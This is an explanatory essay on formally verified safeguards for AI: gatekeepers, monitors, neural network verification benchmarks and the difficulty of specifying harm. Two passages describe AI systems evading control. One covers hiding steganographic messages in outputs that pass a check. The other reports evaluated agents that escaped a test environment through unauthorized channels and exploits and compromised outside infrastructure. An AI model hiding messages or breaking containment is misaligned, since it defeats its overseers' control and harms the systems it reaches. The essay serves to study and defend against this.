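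A monitor on a moving vehicle has to decide within a fraction of a second, but other tasks allow more time. If an AI system designs a computer chip or writes a program, people can wait to use the result until it passes a check, and nothing in the world changes if they reject it.

Such a check can rely on a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to verify. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The original plan for Safeguarded AI applied this idea to whole AI systems, in a process Dalrymple called a gatekeeper.

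AI systems would help human experts write a mathematical model of a particular setting, such as an electricity grid, and a safety specification for it. People would audit every change. Developers would then train a controller in a way that made it easier to verify, while another AI system searched for a proof about it. The proof would have to show that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit for every starting condition in the mathematical model. A formally verified checker would accept or reject the proof, and only a controller whose proof passed would go into service.

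One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The guarantee therefore limits risk, and that limit can be well above zero. Martinez Suñe made this point in reply to a critic who thought advocates were promising a 0% failure rate.

The original plan depended on proofs about the trained controller, which are difficult for large networks. A gatekeeper that checks each output separately avoids that difficulty. It can accept a program or a plan from an AI model of any size, as long as a proof comes with it.

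An AI system could use an output that passes the check to send a hidden message to another AI system or to an accomplice, by choosing among several correct answers. This technique is known as steganography. Ammann proposes that the gatekeeper also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system could then either give that answer or decline to answer, which would convey at most one bit of information beyond the solution itself. If several answers are acceptable, the designers can limit how much information the choice carries.

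That defense suits questions with a single answer and is harder to apply to most useful work. If a program has 100 places where either of two equivalent instructions would do, the choices can carry 100 bits, enough for a short password. A tool could remove some of this freedom by rewriting every accepted program in a standard form, but two programs can do the same job in very different ways. Designers would have to decide how much hidden information to allow.

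Ammann's current plan for Safeguarded AI no longer tries to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, partly because she thinks a timely international agreement has become less likely. The plan still uses the gatekeeper idea for automated control of physical systems, where she describes engineers certifying the combined behavior of a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

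### Does the envelope work for open-ended tasks?

An envelope's checker can stay small however capable the learned part becomes. The monitor in the braking example needs only a speed, a distance and a few constants. If the manufacturer replaces the neural network with one a thousand times larger, the formula and its proof stay the same. With certificates, AI models search for the proofs, so progress in AI makes the search easier without adding anything that people must trust. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that developers have to repeat expensive tests for each new AI system but can reuse a specification and the tools for checking it.

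A more capable learned component leaves the checker unchanged but requires more accurate assumptions about the world. A network trained to arrive as quickly as possible may learn to drive at the edge of what the monitor allows, because that saves time. It would then encounter small errors in the world model far more often than a cautious driver would. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a capable system optimizes against it, so the specification may have to be very accurate.

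Critics mainly object that for open-ended tasks nobody can write that description or define the safe set, the collection of situations the system may enter. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. For example, developers may want a chatbot never to give harmful advice, but whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything about the user's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

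Ammann replies that an envelope needs much less than a full account of human values. Engineers only have to specify which states are off limits in one setting, and they can specify good performance separately. With a backup controller, they only have to require that the system always stays in a state from which the backup can recover. This is less work, but someone still has to define the safe states the backup returns to.

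Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian in a photograph, but "do not hit anything" is easy to express in terms of positions and speeds.

Ammann also suggests defining the safe set narrowly, so that it excludes some harmless things along with everything dangerous. Her example is DNA synthesis machines. She concedes that predicting how ill a virus would make someone is hopeless, but it may be possible to check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. A machine could reject anything that fails this test, though this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The approach is reasonable for such a complicated subject, but it depends on an accurate model of how proteins bind, and the test would miss dangers that do not involve entering cells, such as some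 toxins.

Ammann largely accepts the objection for chatbots. She does not consider guaranteed-safe AI a promising way to make them safe, because natural language is too open a domain. She expects it to work best where the science is solid, as in electricity grids and supply chains, and argues that many such narrow applications could together provide broad protection.

Hatfield-Dodds finds the overall case inconsistent because advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann's post is open to this criticism because she aims the approach at AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a conservative model of that. Ammann's position makes most sense if people never interact with such a system directly and receive only outputs that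 pass a check. She describes the aim as a high-security containment system from which people can still extract useful information, so much depends on whether containment holds.

### AI agents that left their test environments

Developers already test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, in contained environments. In July 2026 containment failed while OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of several models under reduced safeguards, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

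In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called this a security incident. It brought in two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. By late August, it had concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (whether the models pursue the goals people intend) as of security. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), the behavior had appeared in the research environment more than two months before the breach.

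A software envelope is supposed to hold even if alignment fails, because its designers do not assume that the component inside will behave well. Isolation proofs target the kind of break-in that OpenAI describes, but they protect only the software they cover. They also don't rule out communication through channels that the access policy allows. If the policy lets two isolated agents write to a shared service, they can use it to exchange messages, and the kernel will not stop them.

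Monitoring failed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. In a Simplex design, such a warning would trigger the backup automatically. The obvious backup for an agent on a computer is to shut it down, which works well while the agent is still inside its test environment. But shutting it down doesn't undo what it has already done in another company's systems. The monitor would therefore have to block a forbidden connection before it opened, just as the vehicle has to brake while it still has room to stop.

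In several other incidents in 2026, agents under test reached outside systems, which developers blamed on misconfigured test environments. A kernel proof would not have prevented these incidents, because it shows that the kernel enforces whatever policy the engineers set up, even one that mistakenly leaves a route to the internet open. Generating the kernel's configuration from an architecture model, as in HACMS, avoids manual errors in the settings, but if the model contains a connection to the internet, the generated configuration will allow it.

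However, engineers can check the architecture model. The rule "No path leads from the agent to the internet" is far simpler than any rule about harmful advice, and HACMS engineers checked comparable rules about who could send commands to their helicopter. Engineers cannot check in the same way whether people who read the agent's answers or run its code will carry something harmful out of the test environment for the agent.

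## How far can the behavior of a learned component itself be verified?

Isolation, monitors and gatekeepers mostly work without any proof about the neural network they contain. But these safeguards sometimes have to rely on a network themselves, as when a monitor uses one to estimate distances from camera images. Researchers have therefore also tried to prove how trained networks behave. Their tools can now check properties of networks with millions of parameters (the numbers set during training), often within minutes, but these properties are usually narrow. For example, a proof that slight noise in one photograph leaves a network's output unchanged does not show that a vehicle using the network will not hit anyone.

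### Bounds and case splits

After training, a neural network is a fixed formula made of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In the most common design, it then applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A verification tool takes the network, an input region and an output property, and must either prove that the property holds everywhere in the region or find a counterexample, an input that violates the property. The region might be every combination of five sensor readings within certain ranges, and the property might be that one output stays below another.

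Take a tiny network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, that computes

ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the method calculates that their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. The true range is 0 to 1, because the sum equals the absolute value of *x*. The calculated range is too wide because the method adds the two maxima, even though ReLU(*x*) reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and ReLU(−*x*) only at *x* = −1.

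Splitting on the sign of *x* recovers the true range. If *x* is positive or zero, ReLU(−*x*) is zero and the output is *x*. If *x* is negative, ReLU(*x*) is zero and the output is −*x*. The output lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, which proves the property. However, every unit whose input can have either sign may need its own split, and *n* such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

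Tools avoid most of these cases. In a small region, many units never change sign. If *x* ran only from 0.2 to 1, ReLU(−*x*) would always be zero and the tool would not need to split. Tools also use better bounds than plain ranges. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When the tool adds these two bounds, *x* cancels and leaves 1, which proves the property without a split. In deeper networks, such linear bounds leave gaps that can grow from layer to layer, and the tool has to split some units to close them. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" because their ranges are too wide, but they work well in practice.

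No known verification method is fast on every network. Researchers can turn a logic puzzle with yes/no variables into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly check any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

### What the tools can settle

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett (later a coauthor of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal) and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verification method. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that uses 45 neural networks to advise aircraft when to turn. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five inputs that describe the aircraft and produces five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advice. They checked ten properties. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

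The same networks are now among the easier problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers that began in 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

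*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 main benchmarks. The organizers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splits. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, which inflates the overall rate. The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks.

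| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Reworded sentences keep their label | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice obeys one of ten rules | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Pixel noise leaves the label unchanged | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | Control output stays near a linear formula | 15 min on average | 59 | 1 | 0 |
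| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Pixel noise leaves the label unchanged | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Pixel noise leaves the label unchanged | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels leave the label unchanged | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but left more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers unresolved, although VGG-16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to bound with straight lines because they multiply varying quantities together. The benchmark's designers also made the transformer questions harder by removing those that a simple attack or proof could settle.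 But they made the networks easier to verify by using only two or three layers, and these small networks classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90% of the test images in one set of small photographs from ten categories. One network in the competition, trained to be easier to verify, classified 84% of them correctly. For 66% of the images, a tool could also prove that changing each color value by up to 2 steps out of 255 would not cause a mistake. When the developers trained the same design to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

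The verifier is also part of the trusted computing base, and verifiers make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, while the winner proved only 123. ACT also gave ten faulty answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs confirmation. A false proof would be especially hard to expose on the vision transformer benchmark, because its designers had filtered out the questions with easily found counterexamples.

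A small proof checker, like the one in a proof assistant, would largely solve this problem, and the organizers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. Until then, verifiers have to be tested instead, which can work well. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the second-place tool, in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error. But even a flawless verifier may assume exact arithmetic, while the real network runs on a computer that rounds every number.

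### Why robustness is not safety

Most of the image questions in the competition concern local robustness. The verifier starts with one image whose correct label is known and checks whether the network gives the same label to every image that can be made by changing each pixel by up to a small amount. This is useful because attackers can fool many networks with changes too small for people to notice.

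But the guarantee covers only images close to that one. A car's camera constantly produces new images, and each would need its own proof. Robustness also doesn't make a label correct. If a network mistakes a snow-covered stop sign for a speed limit sign, it may make the same mistake on every slightly noisy version of the image. A verifier can prove robustness around a new image without anyone knowing whether the label is right.

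The changes also differ from most that a vehicle meets, because rain, darkness or a different viewing angle alters an image far more than slight pixel noise does. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark does cover camera movement, and the winner settled 99 of its 100 questions. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter, a distance that a vehicle traveling at 10 m/s covers in a millionth of a second.

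A safety engineer wants to know that the network recognizes every pedestrian, but nobody can describe all images of pedestrians as ranges of pixel values. The lack of a specification is therefore at least as serious an obstacle to verification as the size of the network.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA took on learned components in its Assured Autonomy program. In *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a set of slides for prospective bidders, program manager Sandeep Neema wrote that engineers can provide safety assurance for electronic brakes operated by a driver, but not if a camera, a trained network and a controller that learns decide when to brake. He also cited an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that testing alone would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

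The program's approach was "continual assurance", which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines as providing provisional assurance when a system is designed, then monitoring and updating that assurance during operation as the system and its surroundings change. The plan divided the work among teams that verified designs, built monitors, supplied vehicles or maintained the assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that the system is safe. Some of the evidence was conditional. For example, a proof might hold only for clear camera images, so a monitor would have to check that the images were still clear.

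Neema planned three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months, and gave bidders sample targets, but they also had to propose measures of their own. Under the sample targets, teams would end the program able to verify systems with about 100 dimensions (varying quantities such as position and speed) and four to six learned components. Monitoring would use no more than 10% of a system's computing resources, and assurance would need a thousandth of the usual number of physical trials.

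DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first phase, in which teams worked on an aircraft, an army vehicle and an undersea vehicle.

For the undersea vehicle, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a learned component that guided the vehicle as it inspected structures on the seafloor. Vanderbilt's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* separates proof from monitoring most clearly. Its verification methods can show that a network's outputs stay within a known range as long as its inputs do, or that a limited disturbance won't change its classification. Its monitors estimate whether an input resembles the training data by measuring how unusual it is compared with a set of normal examples. For example, if only 1% of those examples are at least as unusual, the monitor would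 give the network's output a low trust score. The monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, but the network can still be wrong about familiar ones.

Vanderbilt wanted its verification methods to handle networks like VGG-16 in under an hour. Four tools in VNN-COMP 2026 reached roughly that scale, each proving at least 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties. The program may deserve some credit, since its *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* list a neural network verification competition among the results. This is probably VNN-COMP, since Taylor Johnson, one of the leaders of Vanderbilt's project, helps organize it.

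HRL Laboratories worked on an off-road army vehicle that used a learned component to separate the ground from obstacles in laser scans. DARPA reports that the team verified "mathematical correctness properties" of this method but does not specify them. A monitor measured how far the vehicle's behavior departed from the mathematical model used in the proofs.

In the air demonstration, the successes DARPA reports came mainly from monitoring. During a live exercise, the software detected an obstacle and steered a small test aircraft around it during taxiing. When something obscured the camera, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. Neither result is a proof about the network that interpreted the images.

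Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an army research center evaluated the technology while working with its developers. DARPA gives no failure rates. Neema himself said that important work remained before real-world use. Ellis and colleagues credit the program with advancing formal methods and monitoring, but argue that researchers still had to work out how such methods fit into the way engineers build and test whole systems.

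### What researchers proved about a taxiing network

The best-documented proofs for this kind of aircraft task concern a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Sydney Katz and colleagues, who described it in 2021, needed a way to specify every image the camera might take, so they trained a second network to generate the images.

The generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the center line of the taxiway, its heading angle, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The researchers joined the generator to the controller, so the combined network turns these four inputs into a control command. The verifier then has to examine only a four-dimensional region instead of every possible combination of pixels.

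VNN-COMP uses versions of this combined network, with about 203,000 parameters. For a small range of positions and headings, a linear formula predicts the control command:

command ≈ *a* × distance + *b* × heading + *c*.

The property is that the network's command never differs from the formula by more than a set margin. Nine of the 13 tools settled all 60 questions, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one. Engineers would need to widen the margin or shrink the region with the counterexample before they could rely on the formula there.

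The proofs let engineers replace a complicated network with a few simple formulas when they analyze the aircraft's movement. Proving that the aircraft will stay on the taxiway also requires a model of how it responds to each command, and engineers have to track its possible positions over many steps. Each step starts from the range of positions left by the previous one, so small margins can add up. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for this harder problem, in which tools analyze a network together with the system it controls.

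The proofs also cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw puddles or parked trucks, the guarantee does not apply when they appear in real camera images. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, the generator is part of the world model, and it is a learned component that nobody has proved accurate.

### Certificates that a network learns

Engineers do not need to follow a system through every step if they can find a set of states that it never leaves. Suppose that each second a controller reduces an aircraft's distance from the center line to 80% of its current value, while wind can add up to 0.1 meters. If the distance is at most 1 meter now, it will be at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 meters a second later. The same calculation applies to every later second, so an aircraft that starts within 1 meter of the line will be within 1 meter of it after any number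 of seconds.

Engineers can describe such a set with a function of the system's state, called a certificate, which is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. In this example, the certificate is the distance minus 1. It has to meet two conditions.

- No unsafe state lies inside the set.
- From every state inside the set, the next state is also inside it.

For complicated systems, people may not be able to guess a suitable function, so researchers train a neural network to be one and use a verifier to check both conditions. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because a bad certificate fails the check.

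The Cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP shows why learned certificates need to be checked after training. Its 12 networks each combine a learned certificate, the controller and a model of the system, for control tasks with two to six dimensions. Three tools settled all 12 cases, verifying six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six.

With neural certificates, engineers therefore do not have to follow the system through time, trust the training process or invent the function by hand. The certificates also cover every state in a region, which local robustness does not. But engineers still have to specify which states are unsafe and supply a model of how the system moves. In another benchmark, the researchers trained a small network to imitate a quadcopter's motion in two dimensions and used it as the model. The verifier checked whether a learned function showed that the controller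 would return the quadcopter to stable flight. The winning verifier proved the condition in 68 regions and refuted it in 12, but these results apply to the imitation, not to a real quadcopter.

The number of dimensions also limits what can be verified. A tool that divided each of six quantities into ten ranges would have a million boxes to check. With the 100 dimensions in Neema's sample target, it would have 10¹⁰⁰. Good tools divide only the boxes that need it, but the largest certificate tasks in Cersyve still have six dimensions. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and nobody has a compact list of the quantities that describe the state of a conversation.

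### Proofs about language models

VNN-COMP's sentence classifiers are the closest it comes to chatbots. One of them recognizes when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small classifier then labels. The verifier's proof covers every point in a box that contains the numbers for many rewordings of the same sentence. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and nobody verifies the language model that produces the numbers.

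Work on whole language models addresses a different kind of question. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so every possible response to a prompt has a probability too. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that the response to one prompt will pass a fixed check. Its tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and used checks for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic language.

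The method builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most likely unfinished one. Suppose that the finished responses that pass the check have a combined probability of 0.55, those that fail have 0.05, and the unfinished ones have 0.40. The probability of passing must then lie between 0.55 and 0.95. If the developers require at least 0.99, they already know that the prompt is risky, because the probability would be too low even if every unfinished response passed.

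Proving that the prompt is safe would require finding passing responses whose probabilities add up to 0.99. That can be practical for short answers, but the probability of long ones is spread over many more possible responses. If the likeliest next token has a probability of 0.9 at each step, the response made up of those tokens has a probability of about 0.003% after 100 steps. Wadhwa and colleagues' main results are about certifying prompts as risky, where their method certified up to 7.6 times as many as a sampling-based method.

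In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also search the tree of responses but steer the search toward harmful ones. The total probability of the harmful responses they find is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of harm. As Wadhwa and colleagues point out, such a minimum can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

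Ordinary sampling provides an upper limit on the probability of a harmful response, but only with a stated level of confidence. By the standard formula that Nazeri and colleagues use, 1,000 harmless responses in a row give 99% confidence that this probability is below about 0.53%. At that limit, a prompt sent a million times would produce roughly 5,000 harmful responses.

These methods, including BEAVER, can handle 70 billion parameters because they run the model on one exact prompt and track the probabilities, rather than passing a range of inputs through the network. VNN-COMP tools cover infinitely many inputs but work on much smaller networks. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results by sampling prompts from a chosen collection. For every model and task they tested, they could state with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the collection were risky. But an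 attacker can write a prompt unlike any in the collection.

The check that decides whether a response is acceptable can also be wrong. It may be a simple search for forbidden text, a code analyzer, or another neural network, and the guarantee is only that the response passes it. The guarantee also applies only to the exact prompt. An AI agent adds every web page and program output it reads to its prompt, so developers would need a new calculation at each step, for text they cannot know in advance.

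## Where did the specifications come from?

A verifier cannot start until someone has written down what it should prove. Nobody has done that for recognizing pedestrians or giving good advice, which is a large part of why proofs about neural networks cover so little. The teams in DARPA's programs mostly avoided the problem by choosing properties that other people had already defined for other purposes, or that the teams could define themselves in terms of memory, messages and distances.

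### What each project started from

For HACMS, Cofer and colleagues wrote security requirements for the whole aircraft, such as that it must ignore malformed commands. They based these on known attacks in the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification, a public catalog of attack methods, and on general principles such as user identification and secure communication. They also worked from the bottom up. They started from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of design and programming mistakes, and tried to eliminate those that many attacks depend on, such as memory errors and numbers too large to store.

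These catalogs describe how attackers get in, but not how to judge whether a command is wise. The HACMS engineers could leave that question out because they trusted every authorized user. But it matters for an AI agent with valid credentials, because people worry about the commands themselves.

The helicopter's rules about which ground stations may steer it came from STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. The engineers also checked that the helicopter granted a level of control only when this was allowed by both its current state and the permissions agreed before the mission. NATO needed these rules to make its members' equipment work together, and the verifiers could simply adopt them.

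The seL4 team had no outside document to adopt, so they wrote a model of their own kernel. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the model as specifying what each operation does but not how. The team then proved that the C code refines the model, meaning that the code does only what the model allows.

The model deliberately leaves some choices open. When the kernel has to decide which program runs next, the model lets it pick any program that is ready, or none. A kernel that always sat idle would satisfy this rule. A second, more detailed model rules this out by making programs take turns in order of priority, and the team proved that the C code follows this model too.

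A team that writes its own specification can easily repeat its misunderstandings in it. The seL4 developers reduced that risk by first writing a prototype of the kernel in the programming language Haskell, in a form that tools could translate into the detailed model. They tried out the design before proving anything about it, by running ordinary software on the prototype with simulated hardware. They also did not have to describe how user programs behave, because the model allows a program running on the kernel to do anything, whether it is harmless, faulty or malicious.

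A compiler is much easier to specify than a kernel, because the program it produces must simply behave as the original does. Fisher and colleagues contrast this with a kernel, whose correct behavior cannot be written down concisely, and suggest that the difference partly explains why seL4 took more work than CompCert. The CompCert developers still needed mathematical models of C and of the processor's instructions, but C has a published standard and processor makers publish manuals.

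DARPA's two prize competitions for software that finds and fixes bugs, the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge, needed even less specification. The organizers did not have to specify what each program was for, because they could treat a crash or an alarm from an error detector as evidence of a bug. A typical detector stops a program that reads or writes memory outside the space set aside for it. The same rule works for a web server and a music player, but it would not catch a payroll program that pays everyone half their salary.

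In the Assured Autonomy program, engineers could specify a taxiing aircraft's behavior by limiting how far it strays from the center line. If a taxiway is 15 meters wide and the aircraft's outer wheels are 5 meters apart, the wheels reach the edge when the middle of the aircraft is 5 meters from the line. The engineers can subtract a safety margin from that distance to set the limit, and they don't have to define what a runway looks like to a camera.

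### Which type is "no serious harm"?

These specifications fall into four types.

| Type | Examples | Who had defined it, and why | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of a known class of fault | Memory safety in HACMS; crashes and detector alarms in the competitions | Security researchers, to record past attacks and mistakes | New kinds of fault, and programs that run smoothly but give wrong answers |
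| Equivalence to a reference | CompCert; seL4 | Authors of the C standard and processor manuals, for programmers; the seL4 team, for its own design | Mistakes in the reference |
| Conformance to a standard | Control levels on the helicopter | NATO, so that members' equipment would work together | Harmful actions that the standard permits |
| Physical limit | Distance from the center line; the HACMS geofence | Engineers, from the size of the pavement or a map | Harm inside the limit, and faulty measurements |

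In nearly every case, someone needed the definition for a practical purpose before anyone tried to prove that a system met it. The definitions also refer to things a computer can check, such as bytes, messages and positions. People seldom disagree about them, as with the rule that a stranger must not be able to overwrite a drone's memory.

"The AI does no serious harm" does not fit any of the four. It most resembles a physical limit, because it concerns events in the world and one could in principle count deaths or injuries. But an aircraft's distance from a line can be measured at any moment, while harm from advice or a new chemical may appear months later and depend on other people's decisions. There is also no complete catalog of the harms a highly capable AI could cause, and no reference system that everyone accepts as harmless.

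Parts of the goal can be written as specifications. A translated program can be checked against the original, a grid controller can be required to keep the frequency within set limits, and a DNA synthesizer can be required to refuse sequences on a list. Guaranteed-safe AI is most convincing where engineers can break a broad aim into parts like these. Its critics and advocates disagree about how much of the danger such specifications would leave uncovered.

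### A proved program that does the wrong thing

Even an easy task can go wrong at this stage. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the result must be in order. In other words, for any two positions *i* < *j*,

output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. A proof checker will correctly accept a proof that the function meets the specification.

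The programmer can add conditions one at a time. For the input [2, 1, 2], each new condition rules out the previous wrong answer, but every condition except the last still allows another wrong answer.

| Condition added | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | [ ] |
| It has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in it appears in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
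| Every number in the input appears in it | [1, 1, 2] |
| Each number appears equally often in both | None |

The last condition requires the result to be a permutation of the input, and together with the first it is enough. Neither condition limits how long the function can take. A function could find the answer by trying every possible ordering, but a list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and a computer that tried a billion a second could take 77 years.

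Experts make the same mistake with real specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled this specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies it. An automated test exposed the gap, which disappears if the specification also requires the result to contain every shared element. Across the collection, such tests found three mislabeled specifications and two inconsistent ones that people had missed.

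An AI system can also satisfy a safety rule without doing anything useful. For example, a chatbot that never replies meets any specification that only forbids harmful advice.

### The case against specifying harm

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the most detailed version of the critics' case. Dickson points out that no DNA synthesizer comes with a proof that it can't make smallpox, and no drone with a proof that it can't hurt anyone. He argues that such proofs would be so valuable that we would already have examples if they were practical.

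Dickson compares the hope for them with what formal verification did for Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

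One of the two difficulties in Dickson's examples is prediction. Most people would agree that a virus that kills millions is harmful, but it is hard to tell from a DNA sequence what a new virus will do. Dickson thinks a precise answer would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell of two billion atoms, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. Google scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

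The other difficulty is definition, as his example of misinformation shows. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and a better simulation would not settle whether that is misinformation.

Dickson adds that a proof about a DNA synthesizer is useful only if the physical machine matches the one in the proof, so buyers would need intensive and continuous inspections. He also expects AI to help much more with proving than with modeling and specifying unless it becomes far more capable than people, and he thinks the help would come too late by then.

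Some advocates have proposed a narrower guarantee than the one Dickson's simulation argument addresses. A commenter on the essay made this objection, quoting a proposal for DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That specification is a list to check against, like the HACMS catalogs, so it doesn't require predicting illness in a simulated body. But a list cannot include a virus that nobody has designed yet, and novel viruses are part of what worries Dickson. Ammann's test for proteins that help a virus enter human cells would catch some of them. Dickson's argument is therefore strong against a proof that a machine can do no harm at all, but much weaker against a proof that it can't do particular harmful things.

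Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a similar position in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He said that he likes formal verification and values a mix of approaches, but that many papers claim far too much for it.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

Dalrymple's sample specification for an AI controller limits the risk of harm relative to a baseline of doing nothing. That way, engineers don't have to define a good outcome or blame the controller for accidents that would have happened anyway.

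Max Tegmark, who coauthored the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, argues in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison suits the baseline well, since drug trials often compare a medicine with a placebo. But drug companies get their numbers by testing the medicine in people, not by deriving them from a model of the body. The analogy is a good argument for requiring a safety bound, but it is not evidence that anyone can prove one.

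The baseline also recreates the empty-list problem, because a controller that never acts can't make anyone worse off than doing nothing would, and so it meets the specification. That is acceptable for an AI that writes software, because nobody is hurt if it writes none. On an electricity grid, however, doing nothing could black out a city, and the specification would not count any of the resulting deaths against the controller. Designers would need a different baseline, such as what the human operators would have done, which would require modeling the operators' decisions. Whatever baseline they choose, the world model has to predict two futures, one with the AI's actions and one without, and somebody still has to define harm.

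### Can AI write the specification?

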